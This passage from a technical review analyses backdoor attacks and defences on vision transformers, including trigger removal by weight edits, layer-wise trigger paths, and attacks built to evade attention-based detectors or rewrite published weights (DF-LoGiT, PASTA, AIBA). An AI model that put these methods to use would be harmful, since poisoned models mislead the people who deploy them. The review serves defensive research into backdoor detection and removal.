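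The exception was the blended picture on CIFAR-100, where the ASR at 5% poisoning fell only from 99.5% to 53.9%. Every other attack ended with an ASR below 5%, so the blended models account for most of the 15.9% average. The edit worked on the blended models for CIFAR-10, so the type of trigger alone does not explain the failure.

### What happens to the target class

Results in the supplement suggest that in some models the edit removed more than the backdoor. The supplement reports precision and recall alongside the ASR. These appear to be for the target class, because every recall on CIFAR-100 is a whole percentage, as it would be for one class with 100 test images. The table shows the models with 5% poisoning.

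| CIFAR-100, 5% poisoning | ASR before / after (%) | Clean accuracy before / after (%) | Target-class recall before / after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 78.7 / 0.0 | 81.5 / 81.8 | 91 / 70 |
| Blended | 99.5 / 53.9 | 82.5 / 81.9 | 92 / 81 |
| WaNet | 75.8 / 0.0 | 71.4 / 70.9 | 75 / 14 |
| SSBA | 98.0 / 0.1 | 82.3 / 82.8 | 89 / 74 |
| BPP | 98.2 / 0.0 | 71.9 / 71.7 | 73 / 38 |
| TrojanNN | 99.7 / 0.0 | 83.1 / 81.6 | 90 / 0 |

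After the edit, the TrojanNN model misclassified every clean image of the target class. Its ASR of 0% is therefore unsurprising, because a model that can no longer predict a class cannot assign triggered images to it either. Clean accuracy barely dropped, since one class makes up 1% of the test set. The WaNet and BPP models also misclassified much of the target class.

This probably happens because the average difference between triggered and clean images contains both the model's representation of the trigger and its evidence for the target class. Karayalçin and colleagues raise this possibility for steering, where subtracting $r^l$ in a late layer might stop the model from ever predicting the target class. To separate the two, one could compute a second direction, the average difference between clean images of the target class and clean images of all other classes, and remove only that.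 If this also reduced the ASR to zero, the original edit would be weak evidence about how the model represents the trigger.

CIFAR-10 provides better evidence for a separate trigger direction. A model that could no longer recognise one of the ten classes would lose about 9.5 points of clean accuracy, but the average loss was 1.5 points, so most of those models must still have recognised most images of the target class.

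### The trigger's path through the layers

Karayalçin and colleagues also steered at each layer to find where it holds information about the trigger. For triggers with a fixed pattern (BadNets, TrojanNN and the blended picture), the all-token vector worked best in the earliest layers. They conclude that the model has not yet moved information about the trigger between patches there, and that it represents different parts of the trigger with different features. For example, an ear of the Hello Kitty cartoon in one patch requires a different detector from a whisker in another. For InputAware, WaNet and BPP, whose effect on the pixels depends on the image, the all-token vector did not reach the trigger's normal ASR in the early layers.

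Much of this early difference follows from how the triggers are made. The embedding step that turns patches into tokens is linear, so the average difference there for a blended trigger is the embedding of $\alpha(k - \bar x)$, where $\bar x$ is the average training image. Adding this vector to a clean image's tokens is almost the same as blending in the trigger picture, so the backdoor responds. Warping is also linear in the pixel values, so for WaNet the average difference is the embedding of the warped average image minus the average image. The average of thousands of photographs is a smooth blur that a slight warp hardly changes, so the vector is close to zero and cannot activate the backdoor.

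The [CLS] vector had almost no effect on the ASR in early layers. The ASR then rose sharply within two or three layers, which marks the depth at which the [CLS] token starts to represent the trigger. For SSBA, the jump came at layer 6 on CIFAR-10 and layer 5 on the other two datasets, and the curves looked similar at 5% and 10% poisoning. The depth of the jump differed between attacks but was fairly stable across datasets for each one.

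WaNet, SSBA and BPP reached the [CLS] token earlier than the fixed patterns. The suggested reason is that a slight warp or a loss of colour levels leaves a small trace in every token, which the model can detect in each token separately, whereas a fixed pattern requires position-dependent detectors. The blended picture covers the whole image, but its path resembles that of a BadNets square, so the difference between the two groups does not match the distinction between patch and distributed triggers.

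Patch triggers arrive surprisingly late, given that the [CLS] token can attend to any image patch from the first layer on. This may be because these models started from pre-trained weights. If the [CLS] token of a pre-trained ViT receives most of its class information in the last layers, learning to add one more feature there may require the smallest change.

### Adversarial examples as a second test

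Karayalçin and colleagues also used adversarial examples to check the path. They applied PGD to triggered images, an attack that changes the pixels in small steps, by at most 8 levels out of 255, until the model changes its answer. At each layer, they compared the resulting change in the [CLS] token with the backdoor direction. A cosine similarity of −1 means that the perturbation reverses the direction of the trigger's effect, and 0 means that the two are unrelated. The table gives the averages for images that returned to their true class.

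| CIFAR-100, 5% poisoning | Layer 5 | Layer 9 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | −0.58 | −0.74 | −0.74 |
| SSBA | −0.47 | −0.92 | −0.91 |
| BPP | −0.27 | −0.80 | −0.88 |
| Blended | −0.14 | −0.87 | −0.91 |
| BadNets | 0.00 | −0.64 | −0.77 |
| TrojanNN | 0.03 | −0.42 | −0.68 |
| InputAware | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.78 |

The order agrees with the steering results, with WaNet, SSBA and BPP appearing first. SSBA's value at layer 5 is weaker evidence than it seems, because its similarity is already about −0.6 in the first layer, where perturbations of clean images produce nearly the same value. Adversarial noise apparently pushes early activations away from SSBA's direction whether or not the trigger is present. High similarity in the last layer is also almost inevitable, because any change that moves an image out of the target class has to undo the evidence for that class.

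Earlier studies of CNNs found that adversarial perturbations disproportionately push clean images into the backdoor's target class, and some defences rely on this. In the CIFAR-100 transformers, this effect was clear only for BPP, where 29% to 41% of perturbed images ended up in the target class, depending on the poisoning rate. For the blended-picture trigger, the share was 0.2%. The CIFAR-10 results were closer to those for CNNs, so the number of classes seems to matter more than the architecture.

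With WaNet and BPP, the perturbed images that reached the target class moved along the backdoor direction from the middle layers on. At 10% poisoning, their similarity to this direction at layer 6 was 0.68 for WaNet and 0.80 for BPP, compared with −0.13 and 0.23 for images that went to other classes. With BadNets, the similarity reached only 0.29, and only in the last layer listed. A perturbation of 8 levels can imitate a slight warp or a change in colour levels but not a white square.

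### DeiT and Swin

To test whether the pattern is specific to ViT-Base, Karayalçin and colleagues fine-tuned DeiT-S and Swin-S on TinyImageNet with 10% poisoning, for 5 epochs with BadNets and 20 with WaNet. Swin has no [CLS] token, so they steered it with the average over all tokens. With BadNets, all-token steering worked from the earliest layers, while [CLS] steering worked only in the last few. With WaNet, all-token steering started working a few layers in, and [CLS] steering around the middle layers.

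The Swin result suggests that this pattern does not require global attention or a [CLS] token. The pattern may therefore depend more on the trigger than on the architecture, but confirming this would require applying the same procedure to a CNN.

### Attention heads and MLPs

The residual stream is a sum, so one can also ask which components wrote the trigger's contribution to it. If $m_\ell$ is what the MLP in layer $\ell$ writes to the [CLS] token, $A^{\ell h}_j$ the weight that head $h$ gives to patch $j$, and $u^{\ell h}_j$ the value of that patch after the output matrix, the final [CLS] token is

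$$z_{\text{final}} = z_0 + \sum_\ell \Big( m_\ell + \sum_h \sum_j A^{\ell h}_j u^{\ell h}_j \Big).$$

Each term belongs to one MLP, or to one head and one patch, so comparing the terms for clean and triggered images shows which components the trigger affects.

*A Closer Look at Backdoor Attacks on CLIP* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied this kind of decomposition to backdoored CLIP models. Patch triggers mainly changed attention heads, mostly in the last layer, while perturbations spread over the whole image mainly changed the MLPs of several late layers. The backdoor did not affect some heads in the last layer, which kept specialised roles such as responding to colour or location. He and colleagues used these findings to build defences that detect the affected heads and repair their output, or reject images that affect too many heads.

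The result for patch triggers fits the late arrival that Karayalçin and colleagues found. The role of MLPs also fits their explanation for faint triggers, because an MLP processes each token separately. The two studies agree less well on timing. WaNet's information reached the [CLS] token around the middle of the network in ViT-Base, whereas the affected MLPs in CLIP were in late layers. The decomposition may explain part of this difference, because it attributes to each component only what that component writes directly to the final token. If a middle layer writes a weak signal and a later MLP amplifies it, the decomposition attributes the amplified signal to the later MLP.

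It is also unclear how many heads a trigger affects. *DetectViT* (Huang et al.) reports that a conspicuous patch captures all the heads, while faint triggers capture some completely and others only partly. In language models, a backdoor seems to depend on very few heads. *Backdoor Attribution* (2025) reports that disabling about 3% of the heads reduced the ASR by more than 90%. A vector built from those heads, applied at a single point, raised the ASR on clean inputs to about 100% or lowered it on triggered inputs to about 0%. This vector controlled the ASR much more than the [CLS] vector did in ViTs, possibly in part because the heads were chosen first.

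Even a complete list of affected heads and MLPs would not show which ones pass the signal to which others. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) traces which connections between a vision transformer's components are responsible for recognising a given class, and shows that deactivating such a circuit can correct a model's behaviour. Karayalçin and colleagues suggest searching for backdoor circuits as future work. This would be easier than most circuit searches because the experimenter knows exactly what the trigger is and what it should do.

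### Detecting a backdoor from the weights alone

If a backdoor writes to the residual stream in early layers, a defender may be able to detect it from the weights alone, without any images. Row $c_i$ of the final classifier's weights is the direction in the residual stream that raises the score of class $i$. Early layers normally build general features, so their output matrices $W$ should not be strongly aligned with any one class, but a shortcut from a trigger to the target class might create such an alignment.

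Karayalçin and colleagues compute $|c_i^\top W|$ for the output matrices of the first $n$ layers and give each class a score $s_i$ based on the entries above a threshold $t$. (Their formula counts these entries, while their text describes adding up the values.) They then check whether the class with the highest score stands out:

$$Z = \frac{s_{\text{top}} - s_{\text{second}}}{\max(\text{std}(\text{scores of the other classes}),\, t)},$$

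and flag the model if $Z > 3$. The method takes about a minute per model and also identifies the target class.

The method found WaNet and BPP easily, and for WaNet it identified the correct class over a wide range of $n$ and $t$. SSBA was a borderline case. The method failed completely on TrojanNN and other patch triggers, as expected from the layer-by-layer results, because those triggers reach the [CLS] token too late to leave a trace in the early layers. It could therefore complement detectors that look for unusual attention, which tend to miss faint triggers. Karayalçin and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who controls training could probably hide this trace.

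A defender who does not know the attack has to fix $n$ and $t$ in advance, and a low $t$ could cause false alarms. If only one class has entries above $t$, the other scores are all 0 and the denominator is $t$. With the counting formula, a single entry gives $Z = 1/t$, which exceeds 3 for any $t$ below one third. The share of clean models this would flag matters as much to a defender as the detection rate.

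The rest of the analysis requires full access to the trigger, which Karayalçin and colleagues name as its main limitation. A real defender would have to reconstruct the trigger before computing the direction and cleaning the model this way.

### Why interventions on CNNs target channels

Defences for CNNs usually act on individual channels or neurons, for example by pruning those that respond to the trigger. One detection method flags channels that can amplify a change in their input unusually strongly. Karayalçin and colleagues note that such methods do not carry over directly to ViTs.

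Channels are a natural unit in a CNN because the ReLU acts on each of them separately. A transformer's residual stream has no such step. Layers write to the stream with one set of matrices and read from it with another. Multiplying every writing matrix by a rotation $Q$ and every reading matrix $R$ by its inverse, $Q^\top$, changes the entries of the stream, but each layer still reads $RQ^\top Q z = Rz$. Apart from the normalisation step, which rescales each entry by its own factor, the model works the same way after any such rotation, so a single entry of a token need not mean anything by itself.

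A backdoor direction can thus spread over all 768 entries of the residual stream. If it spreads evenly, setting one entry to zero removes only about 0.13% of its squared length. A model can also represent more features than the stream has entries, in which case the features overlap and a single entry belongs to many of them. Pruning the hidden neurons in the MLPs (3,072 per layer in ViT-Base) makes more sense, because a non-linear function acts on each one separately.

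By the same reasoning, removing a direction is harder in a CNN. A VGG network has no residual stream, so each layer replaces the previous activations. A ResNet has one, but its width changes between stages (64, 128, 256 and 512 channels in ResNet-18), so each stage needs its own direction. A ResNet also applies a ReLU after each addition, which can reintroduce the removed direction. In the earlier example, the edited layer wrote $(0.8, -0.6)$, which had no component along $\hat r = (0.6, 0.8)$. A ReLU turns this into $(0.8, 0)$, which has a component of 0.48. Deleting a whole channel avoids this problem because a ReLU maps zero to zero.

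### Backdoor directions in CNNs, and other triggers for the same backdoor

CNNs nonetheless have backdoor directions that can be computed in the same way. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) took the average difference between triggered and clean activations in ResNet-18 and VGG-19 and scaled it to length 1. Multiplying this direction by the final classifier's weights gave a large positive value for the target class and small values for the others. So in both architectures, the trigger shifts the features in a fairly consistent direction that favours the target class.

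Abad and colleagues used the direction to search for new triggers, without editing the network. They changed the pixels of a clean image within a small limit to maximise

$$J(x) = -\text{CE}(f(x), y_t) + \beta\,\langle \varphi_\ell(x), d_\ell\rangle .$$

The first term rewards a prediction of the target class $y_t$ (CE is the usual classification loss), and the second rewards activations $\varphi_\ell(x)$ that point along the backdoor direction $d_\ell$. Three defences that repair a backdoored network after training lowered the original trigger's ASR to the level of random guessing, but the new triggers still succeeded on more than 90% of images.

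The same caution applies to the weight edit, because the drop from 97.7% to 6.7% in ViTs was measured only on the original trigger. Another pattern might still produce the target class through a direction that the edit did not change. Running Abad and colleagues' search on the edited ViTs, with a newly computed direction, would test this.

However, the new triggers may have less to do with the backdoor than their success rate suggests. Targeted adversarial attacks often succeed on clean networks too, and Abad and colleagues found that ordinary PGD aimed at the target class did about as well as their guided search. Their analysis also defines the backdoor region as all activations that the classifier assigns to the target class, so it includes every successful adversarial example. They use alignment with the backdoor direction to distinguish backdoor triggers from ordinary adversarial examples,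 but that direction favours the target class, so ordinary adversarial examples would also show some alignment. The most informative control is a network with the same architecture trained on clean data. If the search has to change the pixels much more in that network than in the repaired one, the repair has left part of the backdoor in place.

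## Attacks designed for patches and attention

Most of the triggers compared so far are patterns that the attacker picks, such as a white square or a cartoon. An attacker with a copy of a similar model can instead search for a pattern that such models learn quickly, and an attacker who controls the trained model can write a backdoor into its weights. These attacks show which backdoors are possible in a vision transformer, and these may differ from the backdoor it learns when someone fine-tunes it on images with a white square in the corner.

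### A trigger optimised to attract attention

Yuan and colleagues developed BadViT after comparing plain triggers. Its trigger fills one image patch. Before poisoning any data, the attacker takes a clean pre-trained model and adjusts the patch's pixels until the patch receives as much attention as possible in every layer. The same pattern has to work on all images, and it ends up looking like a small mosaic. The attacker then pastes it on some of the training images and relabels them, and the victim fine-tunes the model as usual.

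Clean models assigned only 0.01% to 0.02% of images with the mosaic to the target class. An adversarial patch aimed at that class would have had a much higher success rate, so the mosaic's success after fine-tuning comes from the backdoor. The table compares the mosaic with a white square in the same position, on DeiT-T after one epoch.

| Poisoning rate | ASR, optimised patch (%) | ASR, white square (%) |
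|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 96.3 |
| 2% | 100 | 94.2 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.02 |
| 0.2% | 95.3 | 0.02 |

The white square starts to work at a poisoning rate between 1% and 2%, and the mosaic below 0.2%, so optimising the trigger lowered the threshold at least fivefold. Even 0.2% of ImageNet is about 2,600 images, twice the number of clean images in the target class. The white square might also succeed at 1% if training lasted longer than an epoch.

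BadViT also works when every poisoned image has its correct label. Yuan and colleagues reused the ImageNet trigger on three smaller datasets and pasted it only on images that already belonged to the target class. When a tenth of that class carried the trigger, the ASR was 95.7% on CIFAR-10 and 99.96% on a dataset of cats and dogs. The network learned the trigger even though the object in the picture also predicted the label. When every image of the class carried the trigger, accuracy on clean images fell from about 94% to 84% on CIFAR-10 and to 48% on cats and dogs, roughly what one would expect if the network had learned the trigger in place of the class.

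It is less clear that attention explains the optimised patch's advantage over the white square. The optimised patch attracts more attention, but it is also an intricate pattern that does not occur in ordinary photographs, whereas white patches are common. Testing an unoptimised random mosaic with the same contrast would separate the effect of attention from the effect of rarity.

Another experiment in the study suggests that attention alone does not activate the backdoor. Yuan and colleagues made six fainter versions of the trigger, also optimised for attention, trained a separate DeiT-T on each, and tested every model with every trigger. On the model trained with the full-strength trigger, the faint ones had an ASR of at most 0.5%. Faint triggers may attract less attention, which could explain that result but not the results of testing the other models with the full-strength trigger. It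 worked on only 10.9% of images for the model trained on the faintest of the first three versions, and on 20% to 96% for the other five. If drawing attention to the patch were sufficient, the full-strength trigger should have worked on all six models. The backdoor apparently also depends on the patch's content, which reaches the [CLS] token through the value vectors.

### Optimised triggers for convolutional networks

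Yuan and colleagues did not test an equally optimised trigger on a CNN, so their results do not show that transformers are easier to backdoor than CNNs. The caption of their main results table mentions CNNs, but the table includes only two transformer families, DeiT and LeViT. Their comparison with ResNets uses only plain triggers.

Optimised triggers for CNNs are several years older. TrojanNN, from 2018, selects a neuron with strong connections to the preceding layer and adjusts the trigger's pixels to activate that neuron as strongly as possible. Retraining then links the neuron to the target class. BadViT uses the same method, but its small patch pushes a different internal quantity to an extreme.

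There is some evidence that optimising an attack makes it more effective in both families. Gong, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective and Resilient Backdoor Attack Framework against Deep Neural Networks*, extended a 2022 attack on CNNs to vision transformers. The attack places the trigger on the pixels that matter most to the model's prediction, and alternates between improving the trigger and training the model. In experiments on both architectures, they report ASR gains of up to 82% over earlier attacks when little of the data was poisoned. To adapt the attack to transformers, they had to choose neurons in a different part of the network and give more weight to the gradients of the neurons that matter for the target class.

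A fair comparison would optimise a 16-pixel patch separately for a ResNet and a DeiT with the same pre-training, using whatever method works best on each, and lower the poisoning rate until the attack fails. Only the difference between the two failure points would be evidence about the effect of architecture. Comparing an optimised patch with a white square on one DeiT reveals more about the choice of trigger.

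### Attacks that alter a trained model

Two attacks on transformers start from an already trained model. DBIA, published in 2021, suits an attacker who does not have the original training data. According to Yuan and colleagues and *PASTA*, it uses substitute data first to create a trigger that attracts as much attention as possible, and then to change selected neurons so that the trigger is tied to the target class.

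TrojViT, published in 2023, assumes an attacker who can tamper with a running model's memory. It ranks the image patches by importance, places trigger patches accordingly, and changes a small number of vulnerable bits in the model's parameters. An extra training step reduces the number of bits the attacker has to change.

DBIA and TrojViT both reach high success rates in other groups' tests. In *PASTA*'s tests on ViT-Base, DBIA had an ASR of 100% on all four datasets and TrojViT had at least 99.6%. In *MEGATRON*, Gong, Tian and colleagues (2024) measured 96% to 100% for both attacks on four datasets. The triggers are very conspicuous, though. DBIA's covers 48 by 48 pixels, or nine image patches, and TrojViT's changed the pixels more than any other attack's in *PASTA*'s comparison.

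These triggers are so large that it is hard to tell how much of the attacks' success comes from the altered weights. Lovisotto and colleagues showed that an adversarial patch filling a single image patch can ruin a clean ViT's predictions, so several optimised patches might push many images to the target class on their own. The repeated tests give one ASR per attack, which does not separate the effect of the trigger from that of the weights. Yuan and colleagues did separate them for BadViT by testing its trigger on clean models, which is one reason BadViT is better evidence about backdoors than either of these attacks.

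### A backdoor written into the weights

DF-LoGiT, from Shen and colleagues, needs no data or training. The attacker downloads a published ViT, calculates new values for a small fraction of its weights, and republishes it. The changes make attention in the first layer respond strongly to a patch that the attacker constructed to match them. The [CLS] token stores the result in a part of its vector that the attacker reserved. The middle layers do not change that part, and the last layer converts it into evidence for the target class.

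| Model | Clean accuracy before (%) | Clean accuracy after (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-T | 72.1 | 70.9 | 99.9 |
| DeiT-S | 79.8 | 79.4 | 100 |
| ViT-Base | 81.0 | 79.7 | 100 |

Another version has three trigger patches and activates only if at least two are present. On DeiT-S, the ASR with two or three patches averaged 98.7%, and the model assigned images with one patch or none to the target class only 0.24% of the time. The attack uses the separate attention heads, since each can detect a different patch and a later step can combine their outputs.

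The design relies on the [CLS] token's access to every patch in the first layer and on the residual connection, which can carry information from the patches to the end of the network unchanged. DF-LoGiT shows that a trained model has enough spare capacity to carry a backdoor this way while losing roughly one point of accuracy.

Shen and colleagues also tried to adapt DFBA, a similar CNN attack, to a transformer. DFBA rewrites a CNN's weights so that a chain of single neurons leads from the trigger to the output. On DeiT-S, their version had an attack success rate of 0% and reduced clean accuracy to 2.1%. They attribute the failure to dilution by global mixing, which fits their finding that the [CLS] token was almost equally likely to look triggered or clean in every layer.

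But a model with 2% accuracy is broken, and almost any signal would be hard to find in it. The experiment shows that this edit doesn't suit a transformer. It would be better evidence of dilution if the edited model still classified clean images well and only the trigger failed. DF-LoGiT itself shows that an attacker can avoid dilution by storing the signal where later mixing cannot reach it.

A backdoor written by hand can work differently from one learned in training. In the poisoned ViT-Base models that Karayalçin and colleagues studied, information about patch triggers reached the [CLS] token late in the network, but DF-LoGiT puts it there in the first layer.

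### A trigger that also works in other patches

BadNets, BadViT and DBIA keep the trigger in a fixed position during training. *PASTA* examines what happens when the attacker puts the trigger somewhere else at test time. It measures the ASR averaged over all possible positions, which the study calls the trigger radiating effect.

The CNN in this experiment had three convolutional and two fully connected layers. It learned a 3 by 3 pixel trigger on CIFAR-10, placed in the corner or the centre, that either replaced the original pixels or was added to them as a faint pattern. In all four cases the attack worked at the training position but failed a few pixels away, where its success rate averaged around 10%. A model unaffected by the misplaced trigger would have about the same rate if the test set included the target class.

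A pre-trained ViT on ImageNet gave very different results for a random pattern that filled one image patch.

| Trigger used to train the ViT | ASR averaged over all patches (%) |
|---|---|
| Replaces the central patch | 99.3 |
| Faint pattern added to the central patch | 79.8 |
| The same, at the weakest of four strengths | 67.0 |
| The same, at the strongest of four strengths | 98.9 |
| Faint pattern added to one of two opposite corners | 68.8 |

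The attacks trained in the centre generally failed in the four corner patches. A faint pattern trained in the top left corner worked well only in the same row and column. Training with the pattern in either of two patches away from the corners raised the average by about 10% compared with training in one central patch.

*PASTA* attributes the effect to self-attention, which relates distant patches to each other, but most of it may have a simpler cause. When the trigger moves by exactly one patch, only the position embedding in its token changes, so the backdoor survives if the pattern contributes more to the token than the position does. This explains why stronger patterns work in more places. It may also explain why the row and column matter, since Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that patches in the same row or column have similar learned position embeddings.

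*PASTA*'s experiment tests the fully connected layers of its small CNN more than the convolutions, so the results don't contradict the usual view that CNNs, unlike vision transformers, have tolerance to shifts built in. When a pattern moves, a filter's response moves with it, but whether the prediction stays the same depends on the later layers. Here those are fully connected layers, which have separate weights for every position. If the trigger was always in the corner during training, they learned what a response in the corner means and nothing about a response elsewhere.

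A ResNet averages over all positions before classifying, so it should handle shifted triggers better than a CNN with fully connected layers. *PASTA* reports that more advanced CNNs on a large dataset also showed only a very limited effect, so fully connected layers cannot be the only cause. The step size may also matter. A ResNet reduces the image by a factor of 32 in total, so a pattern that moves by one pixel falls differently on the resulting grid. It would have to move by 32 pixels to produce the same response one cell further on. The whole-patch steps in *PASTA*'s ViT test are the easiest kind of shift for that architecture. An equivalent comparison would move the ResNet's trigger in steps of 32 pixels and the ViT's in steps of 16, and a second test would move both by a few pixels.

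The effect also does not hold for all ViTs. In the same study, an ordinary BadNets patch the size of one image patch had an ASR above 97% in its training position on four datasets. Its average ASR over all positions was 11% to 15% on three of them and 1.2% on ImageNet, equivalent to about two of the 196 positions. The random pattern that replaced the central patch reached 99.3% on ImageNet.

Either the position or the pattern could be responsible. Near a corner, the average was lower for the faint pattern too. If the BadNets patch was a plain square, the clean training images would contain similar patches with many different labels, so the network would have to learn that a white patch means "airplane" only in one place. A random pattern occurs nowhere in the clean images, so the network would not learn from them to ignore it in other positions. BadViT's mosaic is just as unusual, and its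 average over all positions was at least 99.8% on all four datasets.

The study's attack, PASTA, uses this effect. The attacker trains on nine positions spread over the image, alternating between adjusting a faint trigger and fine-tuning the model. The average attack success rate over all patches was 97.7% on ImageNet and at least 98.9% on the other three datasets. The paper reports a maximum clean accuracy loss of 2.96 points, but its table shows accuracy on ImageNet falling from 77.34% to 73.38%, a loss of 3.96 points.

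An attacker can then paste several copies of the trigger into an image. Region blocking left an average ASR of 61% with one copy and at least 99.99% with ten, because it covers only one place. The three-patch version of DF-LoGiT also resisted region blocking when all three patches were present, with an ASR of 98.8%. When only two were present, covering one left too few to activate the backdoor, and the ASR fell to 14.4%.

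### Attacks meant to mislead attention maps

Wang, Wang and Jing (2025), in *Attention-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers*, observe that earlier attacks on transformers were designed to draw as much attention as possible and therefore left a bright spot on the attention map. Their attack, AIBA, computes an attention rollout for each clean image and adds a faint pattern to the patches that already receive the most attention, usually those that show the main object. It then optimises the pattern for the target class without including attention in the objective. As in PASTA, the attacker controls the training and alternates between improving the trigger and the model.

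Wang and colleagues report that AIBA had higher success rates than earlier attacks on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 and withstood defences better. They argue that a backdoor is unlikely to succeed if it leaves visible anomalies in attention, and include Doan and colleagues' patch-processing detector among the defences that exploit such anomalies. The detector uses only the predicted labels, so this part of their argument holds for region blocking but not for patch dropping.

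AIBA's trigger still receives a lot of attention, but in a place where this wouldn't look suspicious. The attack shows that a backdoor can avoid *abnormal* concentration of attention, but AIBA may still rely on attention as much as BadViT does.

MEGATRON is designed for an attacker who cannot control the training or the labels and can only contribute correctly labelled images. The attacker uses their own model to optimise a trigger so that the last attention layer treats a triggered source image much like an image of the target class. A second objective raises the importance of a whole area around the trigger for that class and lowers it elsewhere. The attacker then hides the trigger in the poisoned images much as Saha and colleagues did.

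On four datasets, the ASR was 96.0% to 96.4% with DeiT as the victim, compared with 78% to 87% for the earlier hidden-trigger attack. The next table shows how much each objective contributed. The third column, which should match the second, is from another experiment in the same paper that varied the weight of the attention objective and included zero.

| ASR (%) | Random trigger | First objective only | First objective only, second experiment | Both objectives |
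|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 52.1 | 92.7 | 82.0 | 96.0 |
| GTSRB | 48.8 | 93.1 | 87.0 | 96.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.2 | 89.1 | 90.0 | 96.2 |
| TinyImageNet | 48.9 | 90.9 | 88.0 | 96.4 |

Most of the gain over a random trigger comes from making the triggered image resemble the target class. The attention objective adds 3 to 7 points in one experiment and 6 to 14 in the other. On CIFAR-10, the results of the two experiments differ by more than 10 points for what should be the same attack, so measuring the contribution of attention would require repeated runs.

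MEGATRON widens the area of high importance on the map instead of trying to make the map look normal. Gong and colleagues say this is why it resists region blocking, since the hottest window often misses the trigger. The backdoor also tolerates small shifts in the trigger's position, with an ASR of 85% to 87% when they moved it within an area of six tokens around its original position.

PASTA comes closest to a backdoor without concentrated attention. Its training objective includes a term that penalises any difference between an image's attention maps with and without the trigger. The table compares several attacks on ViT-Base. The attention change is the distance between the rollout maps with and without the trigger, averaged over heads.

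| Attack | ImageNet: ASR (%) | ImageNet: attention change | CIFAR-10: ASR (%) | CIFAR-10: attention change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASTA | 99.6 | 0.37 | 99.9 | 1.10 |
| BadNets patch | 99.9 | 2.69 | 99.7 | 0.62 |
| WaNet | 96.7 | 1.28 | 99.8 | 2.05 |
| TrojViT | 99.7 | 6.21 | 100 | 23.56 |
| BadViT | 99.9 | 8.89 | 100 | 22.53 |
| DBIA | 100 | 12.02 | 100 | 13.17 |

On ImageNet, PASTA's trigger changed the attention map about 24 times less than BadViT's and was just as successful. Surprisingly, the plain BadNets patch on CIFAR-10 changed attention even less than PASTA did, although nothing in its training discouraged a change. An averaged attention map can therefore look almost normal even when the attacker hasn't tried to hide anything. Similarly, Yuan and colleagues' off-grid white square worked on 91% of images and hardly changed the map.

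A trigger that attracts strong attention can still be hard to remove. In *PASTA*'s tests, BadViT's ASR after region blocking was still 52% on a ten-class subset of ImageNet and more than 98% on the other three datasets, although its trigger fills a single patch and is designed to attract attention. The ASR of the plain BadNets patch fell to between 2% and 34%. *PASTA*'s version of the defence may have located the hottest region differently from the original. Another possibility is that BadViT's patch has a high attention weight but a small gradient, so a gradient-weighted map would highlight a different region.

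The main gap in this evidence is that it doesn't show what individual heads do. Averaging over heads could hide a few that concentrate on the trigger, as some do in backdoored language models, and PASTA's faint pattern might need only one or two. If no head concentrates on the trigger, its information must reach the [CLS] token through the value vectors with an ordinary share of attention, and later layers must amplify it. *PASTA* notes that it is unclear how the transformer picks up the trigger when the attention maps barely change. Measuring the trigger patch's attention weight in each head, and then its contribution to the [CLS] token after multiplication by the value vector, would answer this question for the published attack.

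## How defences made for convolutional networks perform on transformers

Researchers developed most backdoor defences on CNNs. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) surveyed 183 papers that propose a defence. Most tested one to three kinds of model, usually including a ResNet. Karayalçin and colleagues state that such defences work well on convolutional models but lose much of their performance on ViTs. They cite the CIFAR-100 leaderboard of *BackdoorBench*, which includes ViT-Base, for the figures.

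### What a shared benchmark controls

*BackdoorBench* runs 12 attacks against 16 defences in one codebase, at five poisoning rates, on four datasets and four networks. It tests every defence on the same poisoned data and uses only the basic training recipe for each network. Four of the defences that repair a trained network by fine-tuning it each get clean data equal to 5% of the training set. This shared setup removes many of the differences between separate papers, but the networks still differ in clean accuracy, which on CIFAR-100 is 84.6% for ViT-Base and 71.0% for the ResNet-18 variant.

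The benchmark's combined score can also mislead when it is used to compare architectures. The defence effectiveness rate (DER) rewards a fall in ASR and penalises a fall in clean accuracy:

$$\text{DER} = \frac{\max(0, \Delta_{\text{ASR}}) - \max(0, \Delta_{\text{acc}}) + 1}{2}.$$

A defence cannot lower the ASR by more than the attack achieved, so a weak attack limits the DER. BadNets never reached an ASR of 90% on the benchmark's ViT models for CIFAR-100. Even a perfect defence, which removes the backdoor without reducing accuracy, would therefore have a DER of only 0.70, 0.89 and 0.93 on those models at the three highest poisoning rates, compared with 0.99 on a network where the attack succeeds 98% of the time. Karayalçin and colleagues also note that an attack with low-frequency triggers never exceeds an ASR of 5% on the available ViTs, which limits the DER to about 0.52. A lower average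 DER on ViT could therefore simply mean that the attacks worked less well.

The benchmark reports 11,492 evaluations out of 15,360 possible combinations of attack, defence, rate, dataset and network, so at least a quarter are missing. One likely reason is that some defences cannot run on some networks. If so, the averages for ViT and ResNet would cover different sets of defences.

The article's overview of defence results uses the ResNet-18 variant at 5% poisoning. Most defences reduced the ASR without much loss of clean accuracy, but their DER was much lower on TinyImageNet than on the three smaller datasets. Defences can therefore lose much of their effect even when the architecture stays the same.

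### The same default settings on four networks

In a separate test, Abad and colleagues ran 15 defences on ResNet-18, VGG-19, DenseNet-121 (a CNN in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block) and ViT-Base, using MNIST digits, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They used the default settings from each defence's official code.

On MNIST, the CNNs kept their clean accuracy under most defences, while ViT lost a lot of accuracy under many of them. On CIFAR-100, many defences performed worst on ViT. The clearest example is Trap and Replace, which tries to confine the backdoor to one part of the network during training and then replaces that part. It cut the average ASR to about 7% on DenseNet-121 (with about 63% clean accuracy) but only to about 51% on ViT. It was also unstable on the other CNNs, so saying that it failed only on ViT would overstate the contrast.

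On ImageNet, by contrast, Metasift, which selects a clean subset of the training data before the final training, lowered the ASR to 1% or less on all four networks while clean accuracy stayed between 66% and 80%. Abad and colleagues describe ViT with Metasift as the most usable combination. Nearly every other defence either left the backdoor working or destroyed clean accuracy, regardless of the network.

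Many defences therefore perform worse on ViT on two datasets, but this is not a general rule. The default settings could also explain part of the gap. The next table shows averages over all four networks and the attacks on CIFAR-100.

| Defence | What it does | Clean accuracy, no poisoning (%) | Clean accuracy, 5% poisoning (%) | ASR, 5% poisoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
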